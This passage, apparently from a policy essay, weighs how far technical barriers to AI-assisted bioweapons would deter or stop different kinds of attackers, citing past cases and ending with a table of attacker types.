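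Real defences would do worse than this, because the attackers who are not deterred are likely to be more capable and determined. If the barriers stopped only seven in ten of them, the chance would be three times the target. A government should therefore aim for more protection than the simple multiplication implies.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* judges that technical barriers currently make it very unlikely that a lone attacker or tiny group could engineer a virus and start an epidemic. It proposes watching for specific AI abilities that would erode those barriers. This is a sensible way to avoid spending heavily on a threat that may never arrive, but it works only if the response can be ready soon enough after a warning. RAND's hardest measures take more than four years, so a government that waited for the warning would implement them too late.

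Even a small successful attack can unsettle a government. CTC Sentinel reports that the anthrax letters greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet when some senior officials were already pressing to attack Iraq. A government that had told the public its deterrent was working might face even more pressure to overreact.

Planning for a failure could reduce that pressure. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is one of its four authors. The paper ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong, which is useful because almost any explanation will look obvious after an attack.

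### Whom would denial deter, and whom would it stop?

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can keep going. These are the right attributes for judging whether a barrier would stop an attacker, but they leave out motive, which largely decides whether the barrier would deter one. Because motives differ, two attackers with identical skills and budgets can respond to the same defence in opposite ways.

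The table therefore answers the two questions separately. "Evidence" means a real case or trial bears on the answer, though sometimes there is only one. "Judgement" means the answer rests on reasoning or a comparison with other kinds of crime. The answers about stopping people assume today's level of AI help, which could change quickly.

| Attacker | Would denial deter them? | Would it stop them? |
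|---|---|---|
| Curious or opportunistic amateur | Often (judgement, from hijackings and cyber attacks) | Usually (evidence: the Active Site trial and START's records) |
| Person with a grudge against particular people | Rarely (judgement) | Not reliably, because a small attack takes less skill (evidence: START's records) |
| Political group that wants recruits or concessions | Probably, for biological weapons (judgement) | Usually, if it has little money or expertise (judgement) |
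| Lone person who wants mass death | Unlikely (judgement) | Probably, if untrained (evidence: the Active Site trial) |
| Well-funded apocalyptic group | Unlikely (evidence: Aum Shinrikyo) | Uncertain, since Aum failed but a better-run group might not (judgement) |
| Skilled insider | Unlikely, though fear of capture might (judgement) | Poorly (evidence: the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right) |
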